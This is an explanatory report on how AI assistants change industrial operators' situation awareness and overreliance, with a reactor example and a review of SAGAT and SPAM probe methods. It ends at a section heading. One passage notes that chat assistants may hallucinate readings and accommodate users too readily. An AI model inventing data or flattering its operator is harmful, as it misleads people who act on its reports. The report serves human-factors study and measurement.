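# How AI assistants affect operators' situation awareness and overreliance, and how to measure both

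## What do situation awareness and overreliance mean when an operator works with an AI assistant?

Situation awareness (SA) is an operator's understanding of what is happening in the system they run, what it means and what will happen next. An operator is a person responsible for a running system whose state changes while they work. *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making* (Endsley, 1994) traces the idea to military aircrews in the First World War, and it has since spread to air traffic control, power plants, refineries, command posts and hospitals. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, adopted the term in the late 1980s and have argued about it ever since. Overreliance means acting on a machine's output when the available information gave good reason to check or reject it. Both are relevant whenever an operator uses an assistant, which is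 software that informs, diagnoses, predicts or recommends while the operator keeps the final decision.

### A reactor that runs warm

Suppose an operator in a chemical plant monitors two reactors that draw cooling water from one shared pipe. The temperature in the first reactor has risen from 78 to 84 °C in twelve minutes, and an alarm will sound at 90 °C. The AI assistant reports that deposits have probably built up in the heat exchanger and recommends opening the cooling-water valve from 40 to 65 per cent. In fact, the cooling-water pump is failing. The operator could see this from the shared pipe's pressure reading, which is on a display page one click away. But technicians replaced the pressure gauge last week and nobody connected the new one to the assistant, which still uses the old gauge's last reading.

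Endsley's model divides the operator's knowledge into three levels, each building on the one before. At level 1, perception, she notices that the reactor is at 84 °C and warming by half a degree a minute, that the valve is 40 per cent open, and that the water pressure is far below normal. At level 2, comprehension, she combines these readings and interprets them in light of her goals. The low pressure in the shared pipe suggests a problem with the pump, since deposits in one exchanger could not cause it. At level 3, projection, she works out that the reactor will reach 90 °C in twelve minutes, and that opening the valve further will take water from the second reactor, which will then warm up too.

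A trainee may read the same numbers as a veteran but not understand what they mean or predict what will happen next. Endsley attributes this to the limits of working memory, the small store in which people hold and combine information. The trainee has to keep in mind the present readings, the predicted ones and the rules for getting from one to the other. An experienced operator avoids much of this load because she has a mental model, which is lasting knowledge of how the plant behaves, and can recognise the pattern instead of calculating it. Her picture of the plant's present state is a "situation model", which Endsley treats as the same thing as SA. What belongs in that picture differs between systems, so researchers have to establish it for each one.

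The model also separates situation awareness (SA) from decision making. Endsley's example is the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an airliner. Based on reports of the accident, she argues that the crew wrongly identified the aircraft as hostile, and that their rule (warn a hostile aircraft, then fire if it does not turn away) was not at fault. Similarly, opening the valve may well be a sound response to deposits, so the operator who opens it has made a reasonable choice based on a mistaken belief that deposits are present. Conversely, good SA makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it.

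### Knowing the plant and knowing the assistant

An operator who works with an AI assistant has to know about the assistant as well as the plant. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists what this includes: the AI system's status, its goals and assignments, the validity of the data behind its output, its level of confidence, its ability to do the task, and what it will do next.

Endsley's levels of situation awareness apply reasonably well to an operator's awareness of the assistant. She perceives that the assistant is running and that its message shows, say, 80 per cent confidence. She comprehends the message if she knows that the diagnosis is based on a week-old pressure reading. She projects if she expects the assistant to repeat the wrong diagnosis whenever the pump falters, until somebody connects the new gauge. She could know the plant thoroughly and still miss all of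 this, or know exactly which data the assistant lacks without knowing the pressure.

General knowledge of the assistant also differs from knowledge of its current state. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) includes an AI agent's strengths and limitations among the things a human teammate has to perceive. Knowledge of these is closer to a mental model, which training can supply in advance, but no training course would have told the operator about last week's gauge. The National Academies committee expects mismatches of this kind to be common because people and AI systems draw on different sensors and sources and interpret them through different models.

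(In research on AI safety, "situational awareness" also refers to what an AI model knows about itself and its circumstances, which is a different subject.)

### Which part of the work the assistant takes over

"Assistant" covers software that does very different jobs. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) note that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so a designer has to choose which functions to automate and how far. They distinguish four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The degree of automation rises as a machine takes over more of the work and moves from the earlier functions towards the last.

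An alarm filter, which holds back minor alarms to make important ones stand out, belongs to the gathering stage. If it also groups twenty alarms under one probable cause, it is performing analysis as well. Even a simple filter directly affects level 1, and its errors are hard to spot because the operator has to notice that something is missing from the screen. Endsley was wary of displays that remove everything except what a system ranks as high priority, because an operator who has to switch quickly to another goal may need the information that was removed.

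A diagnostic aid does analysis, and the message about deposits is typical of what it produces. The proposed valve setting is a recommendation, which is the third stage. A controller that moved the valve by itself would be at the fourth stage. It would no longer be an assistant in the sense used here, because the operator would not have made the decision.

Chat assistants built on language models (software that has learned from large amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary language) can work at several stages at once. When an operator asks why the first reactor is warm, a single reply may summarize the last hour of readings, name a cause and propose a setting. It therefore makes more sense to classify each reply, or even each sentence, than the product as a whole. Because readings, inferences and advice all appear in the same fluent prose, the operator has to work out which is which.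 Lou and colleagues also warn of hallucination, meaning fabricated content, and of answers that accommodate the user too readily. In a control room, a hallucinated summary could include a pressure that no gauge ever showed. If the same software is given access to the controls, it can reach the fourth stage too.

The stage matters for awareness because operators who no longer work actively with information may keep less of it in mind, a danger Endsley had described by 1987. Operators who have lost track of the system because something else has been handling it are usually said to be "out of the loop".

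### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

People use the next six terms loosely, sometimes as synonyms, and a study that mixes them up will measure one thing and report another.

| Term | Meaning | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | An attitude towards the assistant, which the operator reports | She tells a colleague that it is usually right about heat exchangers. |
| Reliance | Acting on the assistant's output, whether or not the output is right | She sets the valve to 65 per cent. |
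| Overreliance | Relying where the information available to the operator justified checking or rejecting the output | She sets the valve to 65 per cent with the low pressure reading one click away and 84 °C on the screen. |
| Underreliance | Rejecting or ignoring output where using it was justified | On another day deposits really do block the exchanger, every reading agrees, and she dismisses the message. |
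| Complacency | Checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant | After months of good advice she no longer opens the cooling-water page. |
| Automation bias | Using a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence, which leads to wrong actions or missed events | She reads "deposits" and looks for no other cause. On a night without a message, she misses the rise altogether. |

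Trust and reliance are the two terms that most need separating. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It places trust in a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this last step. For example, an operator may trust the assistant but not use it because she has no time to consult it, or because consulting it takes more effort than it saves. It also seems possible for her to follow advice she half doubts because a second alarm is sounding. The paper lists workload, self-confidence and SA among the other influences on what she does. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot replace a record of her actions.

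Calibration, resolution and specificity describe how well an operator's trust fits the assistant. Calibration is the match between trust and the system's real capability. Overtrust exceeds that capability, and distrust falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If the assistant loses half its data and the operator's trust hardly changes, resolution is poor. Specificity is how far trust is tied to particular parts of the system. For example, an operator with high functional specificity accepts the assistant's diagnoses of exchangers but doubts its diagnoses of pumps.

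Both kinds of failure have happened outside the laboratory. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty's navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of their benefit. Lee and See call these failures misuse and disuse, which correspond roughly to overreliance and underreliance.

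Whether an operator has overrelied depends on what she could have known at the time and how much time and effort a check would have taken, though exactly where to set that standard is a harder question. If the pressure gauge itself had frozen at a normal value, and everything else on the display had agreed with the assistant, the operator who opened the valve would have relied on a wrong output without overrelying. An operator who follows a recommendation despite plain warning signs has overrelied, even if the recommendation turns out to be correct.

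Complacency and automation bias overlap, and a single event can show both. They differ mostly in timescale. Complacency is a habit of checking the assistant too little, which develops over many shifts and causes no visible harm while the assistant is right. Automation bias occurs in a particual judgement, when the operator relies on the assistant's message instead of looking for the information herself. It can affect an operator on her first day with the system, before she has had time to become complacent.

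### In the head, in a cycle, or across the whole team

Endsley treats SA as knowledge in the operator's head that can be compared with the true state of the plant. Smith and Hancock (1994), in *Situation Awareness Is Adaptive, Externally-Directed Consciousness*, deny that it is a snapshot of a mental model. They borrow the psychologist Ulric Neisser's perceptual cycle, in which information from the environment changes what a person knows, and her knowledge directs what she does and where she looks next. They define SA as whatever keeps this cycle running competently. Their evidence is the air traffic controller who "loses the picture". Experienced controllers often notice that they are losing it, so Smith and Hancock argue that something beyond the picture must build it and judge whether it is good enough.

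Endsley's model weakens that argument, because it includes people's confidence in their own SA, and a controller whose confidence was dropping would notice too. In her 1994 chapter, Endsley also describes goals and memory as directing attention, and SA as something people build up over time. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley (2015) replies that criticisms of her model rest on misreadings, which is a fair reply to the charge that the model is static. The two views still differ in emphasis, and this affects how one would measure SA. Under the first view, a researcher would ask the operator what the pressure is, why the reactor is warming and when it will reach 90 °C, then compare her answers with the plant's log. Under the second, the researcher would record what she expected, where she looked (for example, whether she opened the cooling-water page and how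 soon after the message), and what she did with what she found.

The third position treats situation awareness as a property of the whole system of people and technology. Awareness is the knowledge active in that system for a particular task, some of it in people and some in devices, and these pieces of knowledge have to be compatible but need not be the same. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, give the example of a fire crew. A handheld analyser registers toxic gas above a threshold, the firefighter who reads it decides to leave the building, and the commander outside sees him pause in the doorway and orders the crew back to the vehicles. No one person has or needs all the information. *Is situation awareness all in the mind* also analyses the whole system, and concludes that this view explains the most.

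To study SA in this sense, Stanton and colleagues watched teams in simulators of a frigate's operations room, where an observer sat behind a crew member and listened to the radio traffic. They interviewed an expert about the decisions in each scenario, extracted the items of knowledge involved, and drew networks showing which items were used in each phase. Applied to the reactor, the method would locate the fault quickly. The new gauge showed the low pressure, but the assistant's data didn't include it and the operator never learned of it. The method is less good at establishing what anybody knew at a given minute, because an interview afterwards gives a reconstruction of what people knew.

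SA can also be assessed for a team, a level between the individual and the whole system. Endsley defines team SA as the degree to which every member has the SA that their own responsibilities require. If two people need the pressure reading and only one has it, the team falls short, however well informed that person is. Shared SA covers only the information that members need in common. To measure both, an evaluator would question the operator, the shift supervisor and the field technician separately, score each person's answers against what their job requires, and then compare their answers on the information they all need.

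Two objections are more basic than the choice of unit. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *State-of-Science*, point out that experts' mental pictures of a situation are sparse and abstract, so a better understanding may match the readings on the display less closely. A veteran might fail a question about the exact valve position and still control the reactor better than a trainee who answers it correctly. This is a strong objection to questions about isolated readings, but a much weaker one to questions about causes and consequences. The second objection is that SA explains nothing because the reasoning is circular. An operator acted wrongly because she had lost SA, and we know she had lost it because she acted wrongly. Pew (1994), in *An Introduction to the Concept of Situational Awareness*, reports a colleague's view that SA resembles the emperor's new clothes and that researchers are really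 after good performance. Pew himself thinks SA can't be defined apart from the needs of a particular task, but that it can be measured separately from overall performance. Researchers can avoid the circularity if they establish what the operator knew without looking at what she did.

Researchers still disagree about what SA is. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) found that all fourteen systematic reviews they examined refer to Endsley's three levels, yet they regard SA as a family of ideas that vary with the setting and the unit of analysis. Stanton and colleagues recommend matching the model to the problem, using the loss of Air France flight 447 as an example. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew understood neither why it had disconnected nor that the aircraft had stalled. Analysts can treat the accident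 as a failure of a pilot's knowledge, of the crew's knowledge, or of the link between instruments and people.

Overreliance is something a person does, and judging it requires knowing what that person knew or could have found out. An analysis of overreliance on an assistant therefore has to start with the individual operator and the three levels of awareness. If she did not know, the distributed view then helps the investigator look for where the reading stopped on its way to her. Whether the assistant itself has awareness, which Stanton and colleagues call a particularly controversial notion, makes no difference to that search, because the old gauge's last value was in the assistant's data either way.

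## How does an assistant change what the operator knows about the system?

In the reactor example, the operator was one click away from the pressure reading but did not see it, perhaps partly because the assistant's message gave her an answer before she had looked for one. An assistant can lower awareness in several ways like this and raise it in others, and more than one of these effects can occur in the same minute. The assistant that steered her away from the cooling-water page may also have detected the temperature rise sooner than she would have.

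### Leaving people to monitor

Concern about how automation affects operators predates AI assistants. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described process plants where automatic controllers handled normal running and people stood by for the rest. Its central irony is that the more advanced the control system, the more may depend on its operator. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave people the tasks that nobody worked out how to automate. The operator then has to monitor whether the controller is working and take over when it is not, and automation makes both tasks harder.

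Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log helps less than one would hope, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the designer installed it because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

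Taking over is hard because an operator needs time to build a picture of the plant. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator keeps few raw readings in her head and mostly remembers the predictions and decisions she has worked out from them. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to step in when an alarm sounds doesn't have that time.

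Bainbridge's argument fits an assistant less exactly than it fits an autopilot, because an assistant leaves the final decision with the operator. But an operator who decides just by clicking "accept" has a job close to the one Bainbridge described. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that all the problems Bainbridge described carry over to AI as long as people have to correct its deficiencies. Both papers argue from other people's studies, and both combine several causes that need to be tested separately.

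### Attention moves to the recommendation

An assistant gives the operator one more thing to look at, which leaves less time to look at the instruments. This affects perception, level 1 of situation awareness, and an eye-tracker can record the shift in gaze directly.

*Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment* (Willems and Heiney, 2002) studied sixteen certified American controllers in a simulator. They worked with paper flight strips, with electronic strips that flagged conflicts between aircraft, or with a tool that predicted conflicts and let them test a change of plan before making it. Each controller took turns as radar controller, who directs the traffic, and as data controller, who assists. As automation increased, the data controllers looked less at the radar display and more at the tool. When traffic grew heavier, their gaze shifted back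 towards the radar.

Attention does shift, but it is much less clear whether the shift reduced the controllers' awareness. Willems and Heiney state in their abstract that awareness fell as automation increased. In one part of their summary, they report that it was lowest with the electronic strips, and in another that it was lower with the full tool, on some measures and in heavy traffic. The controllers were also new to the tool and had years of practice with paper strips, which could explain some of the loss.

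In the second route, the operator does check the instruments, but fewer of them. Willems and Heiney, drawing on earlier work by Mosier and Skitka, describe a decision aid as a shortcut. A controller may accept its output without further analysis and discount whatever conflicts with it. Endsley calls this anchoring. People start from the recommendation and then look for information related to it, which tends to favour information that agrees. At the reactor, the operator opens the heat exchanger's page, finds a temperature that deposits would explain, and stops. She has missed a reading (level 1) and never considered the pump (level 2). An evaluator can look for this by checking which pages she opened before deciding, and whether any of them could have proved the assistant wrong.

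Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. Complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete, and the operator shifts attention from the task that seems to run itself to the others. Automation bias comes from saving attention in a similar way within a single judgement. Each time nothing goes wrong, she has a little more reason to check less next time. Their account also allows for an operator who looks directly at a pressure reading that contradicts the automation but fails to take it in. An eye-tracker or a log of clicks would then record a proper check, and only asking her about the pressure would reveal that she didn't know it.

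### Being told and working it out

An operator who reads a message that deposits have built up may understand the plant less well than one who reached a diagnosis herself, even if the message is correct. Bainbridge speculated about a similar problem with displays. Memory research suggested that people remember material better the more they process it for meaning, so she wondered how much an operator would learn from a display so clear that it needed no thought.

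In a classic 1995 test, Endsley and Kiris gave participants a car-navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a recommendation, and varied how much of the work the system did.

| Level of control | Who decides | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The participant | The participant |
| Decision support | The participant, after a suggestion from the expert system | The participant |
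| Consensual | The expert system, if the participant agrees | The expert system |
| Monitored | The expert system, unless the participant vetoes | The expert system |
| Full automation | The expert system | The expert system |

The experimenters paused the task to ask participants about the situation. Later, the expert system failed and participants had to decide alone. Participants knew the basic data (level 1) about as well with the expert system as without it. Their comprehension (level 2) was worse with automation than under manual control, most clearly under full automation. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Willems and Heiney, who review the experiment, add that participants at the lower levels of automation stayed involved in the decisions and were better able to do the task by hand when they had to.

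People who had stopped paying attention should have lost the data as well as its meaning, but the participants lost only the meaning. Endsley and Kiris therefore concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, rather than complacency or a lapse of vigilance. I think "most likely" fits the strength of the evidence.

Participants under full automation neither decided nor acted, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of not deciding from those of not acting. It also measured how long participants took to decide after a failure, whereas the reactor operator needed to notice a wrong recommendation.

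A later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), compared a finer range of automation levels in a dynamic control task. According to Willems and Heiney's summary, people recovered from failures better when they had kept some part in carrying out the task, and worse when the automation had let them queue up targets well in advance. Yet awareness was better at some of the higher levels of automation, so handing over work does not always lower it.

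In a control room, this route would show up as an operator who can state the temperature and the valve position but cannot explain why the reactor is warming, or can explain it only in the assistant's words.

### Acting, practising and asking

An operator who moves a valve and watches the temperature respond learns how the plant is behaving today. If the reactor barely cools, she has a clue that the water supply is weak. When software makes the adjustment, she loses that clue and some of her ability to project (level 3). Bainbridge points out that automatic control can hide a failure by correcting for it. If a controller had been opening the valve a little at a time all night, the reactor would have stayed at 78 °C while the pump weakened, until the valve could open no further. An assistant that only advises leaves most of this feedback in place. One can check whether the operator has lost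 it by asking her how far the temperature will fall if she opens the valve by another ten per cent. Endsley and Kiris listed changed feedback among the possible causes of the out-of-the-loop problem, but their results suggested that passivity was the cause.

An assistant can also gradually erode what the operator knows. Bainbridge argues that people retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and that they develop knowledge of a process only by using it and getting feedback on the results. An operator who stops diagnosing faults will gradually lose the mental model that supports levels 2 and 3 of situation awareness. Bainbridge suspected that operators in the automated plants of her day relied on skills they had learned under manual control, which the next generation would not have. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because they rarely need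 an operator to step in. Pilots have reported losing skills to automation, but in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley found relatively little research on how AI affects skills. Skill loss would appear as a growing gap between operators' diagnoses with the assistant and without it, which an experiment lasting one afternoon could not detect.

Finally, consulting an assistant adds to the operator's workload. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath in which the whole system performed worse with a computer aid, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their load. Their careful checking took time they could have spent on the process. While the reactor operator types a question and reads the reply, the second reactor may start to warm, and she will perceive it late (level 1). An observer could detect this as a gap in her scan of the instruments that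 begins and ends with the exchange.

### How an assistant can add to awareness

When a pump trips, dozens of alarms may go off within seconds. Despite her doubts about automation, Bainbridge thought that operators in a large plant need alarms, and preferably some automatic analysis of them, to get to the right place quickly, and that a mass of flashing red lights would only confuse them. An effective alarm filter helps level 1 situation awareness (perception) and should shorten the time from the first alarm to opening the right display page.

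An assistant can also bring together data that the operator would otherwise have to collect. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes air traffic supervisors who decide when to split or merge sectors of airspace. The information they need is spread across several platforms, and no integrated tool supports the decision. Combining such data helps level 2 because the operator can see how values relate without having to remember some of them. An assistant that placed the shared pipe's current pressure beside the two reactor temperatures would have made the pump an obvious possible cause, while leaving the diagnosis to the operator. She should then identify the right cause after opening fewer pages.

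Trends and forecasts help with level 3. Mussi and colleagues use a quantity from power-grid control called the last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If the reactor will reach its alarm in twelve minutes and a standby pump would need five minutes to restore the flow, the operator has seven minutes to decide to use the pump. A display that counts down those seven minutes spares her the arithmetic, and researchers can test the benefit by asking her how long she has left.

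The last gain is time to look around, which can help at any level of situation awareness. Bainbridge reports a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots flying on autopilot said they planned in more depth during aircraft emergencies, perhaps because they no longer had to fly by hand. They said they planned in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was handling them. Freed time improves awareness only if the operator spends it on the system, so studies should record where she looks.

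Most of this comes from reasoning about design, and the evidence on freed time comes from pilots' own accounts. Operators who read a convenient display may still end up with the shallower knowledge that Endsley and Kiris found.

### What language models change

*Ironies of artificial intelligence* describes five ironies. The first, that AI is still not very intelligent, is based partly on the early 2023 version of ChatGPT and quickly became dated. The other four become stronger as AI improves. An operator's understanding of a system can fall behind as the system keeps learning. Both developers and users have difficulty seeing its limits and biases. A more capable system also makes people less used to compensating for its faults, and its natural language makes its reliability harder to judge.

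People who sense that their awareness is poor tend to act cautiously and gather more information. But people judge their own awareness badly, so operators may not compensate when an assistant reduces it. Endsley cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46 per cent believed that Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, improved their awareness, while 45 per cent reported more complacency. She suggests that both could be true if awareness becomes more variable, improving when drivers use the freedom to look around and worsening when their minds wander.

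The point about language applies to level 1. An operator judges a reading partly by where it came from, how recent it is, how noisy it looks and whether anything contradicts it. A frozen gauge shows a perfectly flat line, which an experienced operator distrusts immediately. A chat assistant that writes "cooling-water pressure is normal" hides the line that would have made the operator suspicious. An operator who relies on such summaries instead of the displays may know a value without knowing its age or source, and an interviewer can check this by asking her for the age and source.

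A chat assistant's answers also depend on what the operator asks, whereas a wall of displays shows her things she didn't think to ask about. If she types "how bad are the deposits in the first exchanger?", the reply may well discuss deposits and leave out the pump. She would then know mostly about what she asked, with gaps at level 1 and a wrong explanation at level 2. Two operators on the same shift could understand the same plant differently.

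The delay from using an assistant is easier to calculate. Suppose each exchange takes ninety seconds to type, wait for and read. Three exchanges use four and a half of the seven minutes available for choosing the standby pump, and the reactor warms by more than two degrees in the meantime. Unless the assistant updates its first answer, that answer now understates the reactor's temperature, and any projection based on it will predict further warming later than it happens.

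When an assistant invents a reading, it gives the operator false information, and she may base a plausible diagnosis and forecast on it. The other routes mostly leave gaps in what she knows, which she might notice. If the study has a log of the plant, researchers can clearly identify the error when she reports a reading that never existed.

Language models do invent facts, but that doesn't show how their inventions, summaries and delays change an operator's awareness. Endsley bases the point about missing cues on design principles and earlier research, and does not test it on operators. The effects of question wording and delay are conjectures based on how chat assistants work. The experiments with present-day assistants come later in this report.

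### What the routes predict

The routes predict different errors, so a study can distinguish them by testing operators on both readings and causes. If an operator's attention moved to the assistant, then after reading the message about deposits she should know the readings it mentioned and miss the ones it left out. If she became passive instead, she should know both sets of readings but fail questions about causes. In that case, writing down her own diagnosis before the message appears should restore her comprehension, while reminders to look at the instruments should help little.

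If lost feedback reduces operators' awareness, those who approve a valve setting with a click should be worse at predicting how the plant will respond than those who set the valve by hand on the assistant's advice. If operators' mental models decay, there should be no difference on the first day, but one should appear after months of use when the assistant is switched off. It should be largest among recruits who never ran the plant without an assistant. If the burden of asking the assistant reduces awareness, the effect should last only as long as each exchange and be larger when the process is faster.

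The gains also depend on conditions. Filtering should help when there are many alarms and make little difference when there are few. Combining data should help only where the operator previously had to search for them. With language models, experimenters can leave a reading out of a summary, or put in a false one, and then ask the operator about that reading.

An assistant may raise operators' awareness of what it reports and lower their awareness of everything else by the same amount. A study that reports only an average score would then find no effect. To detect the change, researchers have to score each level of situation awareness separately, and score awareness of information the assistant supplied separately from awareness of other information.

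## How do probe questions measure situation awareness?

Researchers ask operators questions, called probes, about the system and compare the answers with what was really happening, so that they can score each level of situation awareness separately. In the best-known method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they stop a simulation without warning, hide the displays and ask about the situation at that moment. In the main alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), they keep the task running and the displays visible, and time the answers.

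### How SAGAT works

A SAGAT study starts with an analysis of the operator's goals, called goal-directed task analysis. Researchers interview experienced operators and divide a broad goal, such as keeping both reactors within their limits, into the decisions it involves. For each decision, they list what the operator has to perceive, understand and predict. To decide whether the cooling is adequate, the reactor operator needs to know the two temperatures and the pressure in the shared pipe (level 1), why the first reactor is warming (level 2) and how much time is left before the alarm (level 3). This list determines what counts as awareness in the study. If the researchers leave out the water pressure, an operator who never looked at it can score 100 per cent. Moens and colleagues report that the published instructions for the analysis are largely conceptual and leave ambiguities, so two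 teams could derive different lists for the same plant.

The researchers then turn the list into questions. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* summarises Endsley's advice that a question should concern something relevant to the operator's awareness, be clear, avoid matters of opinion and be easy to mark right or wrong. For example, "What is the temperature in the first reactor?" is a better question than "Is the first reactor running warm?", because operators may disagree about what "warm" means.

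The simulation stops at a random moment and every screen goes blank. The operator answers ten to fifteen questions covering all three levels, ideally within two minutes, and the simulation then resumes from where it stopped. The timing is random so that operators can't prepare by memorising the gauges just before a freeze. Participants practise beforehand so that the first freeze doesn't surprise them.

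When the simulation freezes, the simulator saves the true state of the plant. Researchers score each answer against that state, allowing a margin of error set in advance based on what the job requires. If the first reactor is at 84 °C, an operator who answers 83 °C would make the same decisions as one who knew the exact temperature, so a one-degree margin is reasonable, but an operator who answers 78 °C has missed the whole rise. For questions about causes, experts who know the full scenario agree on the right answer. To check predictions, researchers can run a copy of the simulation forward with nobody touching the controls.

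An operator's score at each level is the percentage of questions at that level answered correctly. Scores at different levels are hard to compare because the questions often have different formats. An operator who is guessing has a 25 per cent chance of getting a four-option question right, but almost no chance of giving the correct temperature. Comparing answers to the same questions with and without the assistant is safer.

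Many researchers depart from this procedure. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, a flight-simulator study, the experimenters froze the simulation at six predefined points, for up to five minutes each, and combined the correct answers to 38 questions into one score. In *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, staff in a command-post exercise answered a questionnaire at two set times each day. Set times are understandable because a large exercise can hardly stop at random, but people who expect the questions can prepare for them. A single score also doesn't show how well people did at each level of situation awareness.

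### Six questions for the reactor operator

Suppose the simulation freezes just after the assistant has named deposits in the heat exchanger as the cause of a problem. The researchers then ask questions to find out what the operator understands about the plant and about the assistant.

| Level | Subject | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plant | What is the temperature in the first reactor? | 84 °C, within 1 °C |
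| 1 | Assistant | What cause did the assistant give in its latest message? | Deposits in the heat exchanger |
| 2 | Plant | Why is the first reactor warming: deposits, a failing pump, a change in the feed or a faulty thermometer? | A failing pump |
| 2 | Assistant | Which of the assistant's inputs, if any, is out of date: reactor temperature, valve position, water pressure or none? | Water pressure |
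| 3 | Plant | If nobody changes anything, in how many minutes will the first reactor reach 90 °C? | 12, within 2 |
| 3 | Assistant | If the water pressure falls further, will the assistant take that into account? | No, it will keep using the old gauge's last reading |

The question about out-of-date inputs is fair only if the operator could have found the answer, for example in the shift log or from a time stamp beside the assistant's data. Otherwise it tests whether she can guess. The two-minute margin on the alarm is arguably generous, since she has only seven minutes to decide about the standby pump.

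When the assistant is wrong, researchers lose information if they mark answers only as right or wrong. If the pump is the real cause, an operator who blames a faulty thermometer and one who blames deposits are both wrong, but only the second has given the assistant's answer. A third operator may remember that the assistant named deposits and still blame the pump, having read the message and disagreed with it. Researchers can separate these cases by comparing operators' answers about the assistant with their answers about the plant, though an operator could also have arrived at "deposits" by herself.

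An experiment by Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, shows why it helps to separate questions about a robot from questions about the surroundings. Thirty participants worked with a four-legged robot in a cluttered room that imitated a search-and-rescue site. The robot looked for stations, and participants walked to each one to do a word puzzle. Some wore augmented-reality glasses that drew the robot's position and route onto their view of the room, while others had the same information on a phone. The experimenters froze the task and asked about the robot and about the surroundings, where hazards included a remote-controlled car and an obstacle at head height.

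The glasses improved participants' perception of the robot, but not their comprehension or projection of what it was doing, or their awareness of the surroundings at any level. Eye-tracking suggested that this was because participants had shifted their attention from the map to the graphics in the glasses. A single overall score would have combined the one measure that improved with the five that did not.

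### What an average can hide

The numbers in this example are invented. Twenty operators work with the assistant and twenty without it. Each operator answers ten questions at every level, so each group gives 200 answers per level.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, perception | 88% | 90% | +2 |
| Level 2, comprehension | 75% | 74% | −1 |
| Level 3, projection | 62% | 49% | −13 |
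| Average | 75% | 71% | −4 |

Average scores are similar with and without the assistant, but operators who use it are much worse at predicting what will happen next. They could describe the plant's current state accurately and still be surprised by an alarm.

The standard error measures how much a result would vary by chance from one sample to another. For a difference between two proportions it is √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂], where each p is the share of correct answers and each n is the number of answers. For projection this gives √[(0.62 × 0.38)/200 + (0.49 × 0.51)/200], or about 4.9 percentage points. The 13-point loss is 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For the average, the standard error is 2.4 points and the four-point difference is only 1.6 times as large, so a researcher using the usual threshold of about 2 would report no significant effect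 on the average.

This calculation treats every answer as independent. In practice, some operators know more than others, so answers from the same operator are correlated, and the true uncertainty is usually larger than calculated. A real analysis has to account for this correlation.

Researchers can also compare single questions. The loss in projection might come entirely from the question about the alarm, and a countdown on the display could then fix it. But these comparisons need many operators. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used SAGAT with six professional pilots who supervised up to 15 simulated drones. With six people, one pilot's answer changes the score on a question by 17 percentage points.

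### SPAM and questions during the task

Researchers can't stop a working plant to ask questions, and an operator may not need to remember a value that she can look up in a second. Durso and colleagues designed SPAM for use while the task continues. The operator first receives a ready signal, such as a light or a short message. She accepts when she has a moment, and then a question appears, such as "Is the pressure in the shared pipe above or below normal?" All her displays stay visible while she answers.

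Researchers record whether the operator's answer is right and how long it took. They can also use the delay before she accepted the question as a rough sign of how busy she was. An operator who already knows the pressure might answer in two seconds, one who knows which page shows it might need five, and one who has to search might need fifteen. SPAM therefore measures whether operators know where to find information, which SAGAT does not. Accuracy is less informative in SPAM because anyone with enough time can look up the answer, so researchers rely mainly on response time.

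Response times are also hard to interpret. An operator who checks the reading before answering looks less aware than one who guesses quickly and correctly. A slow answer may reflect a heavy workload rather than a poor understanding of the plant. Busy operators may also put off the question until the rush is over, so researchers learn mostly about calm periods. At the reactor, the operator would probably be least willing to answer while the temperature was rising and she was typing to the assistant, which is when her awareness matters most.

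Other real-time probes have no ready signal. A researcher may play a supervisor who phones the control room and asks for the water pressure. The call blends into the work better than a pop-up question, though the operator still has to stop and answer.

### SACRI and changes in a process

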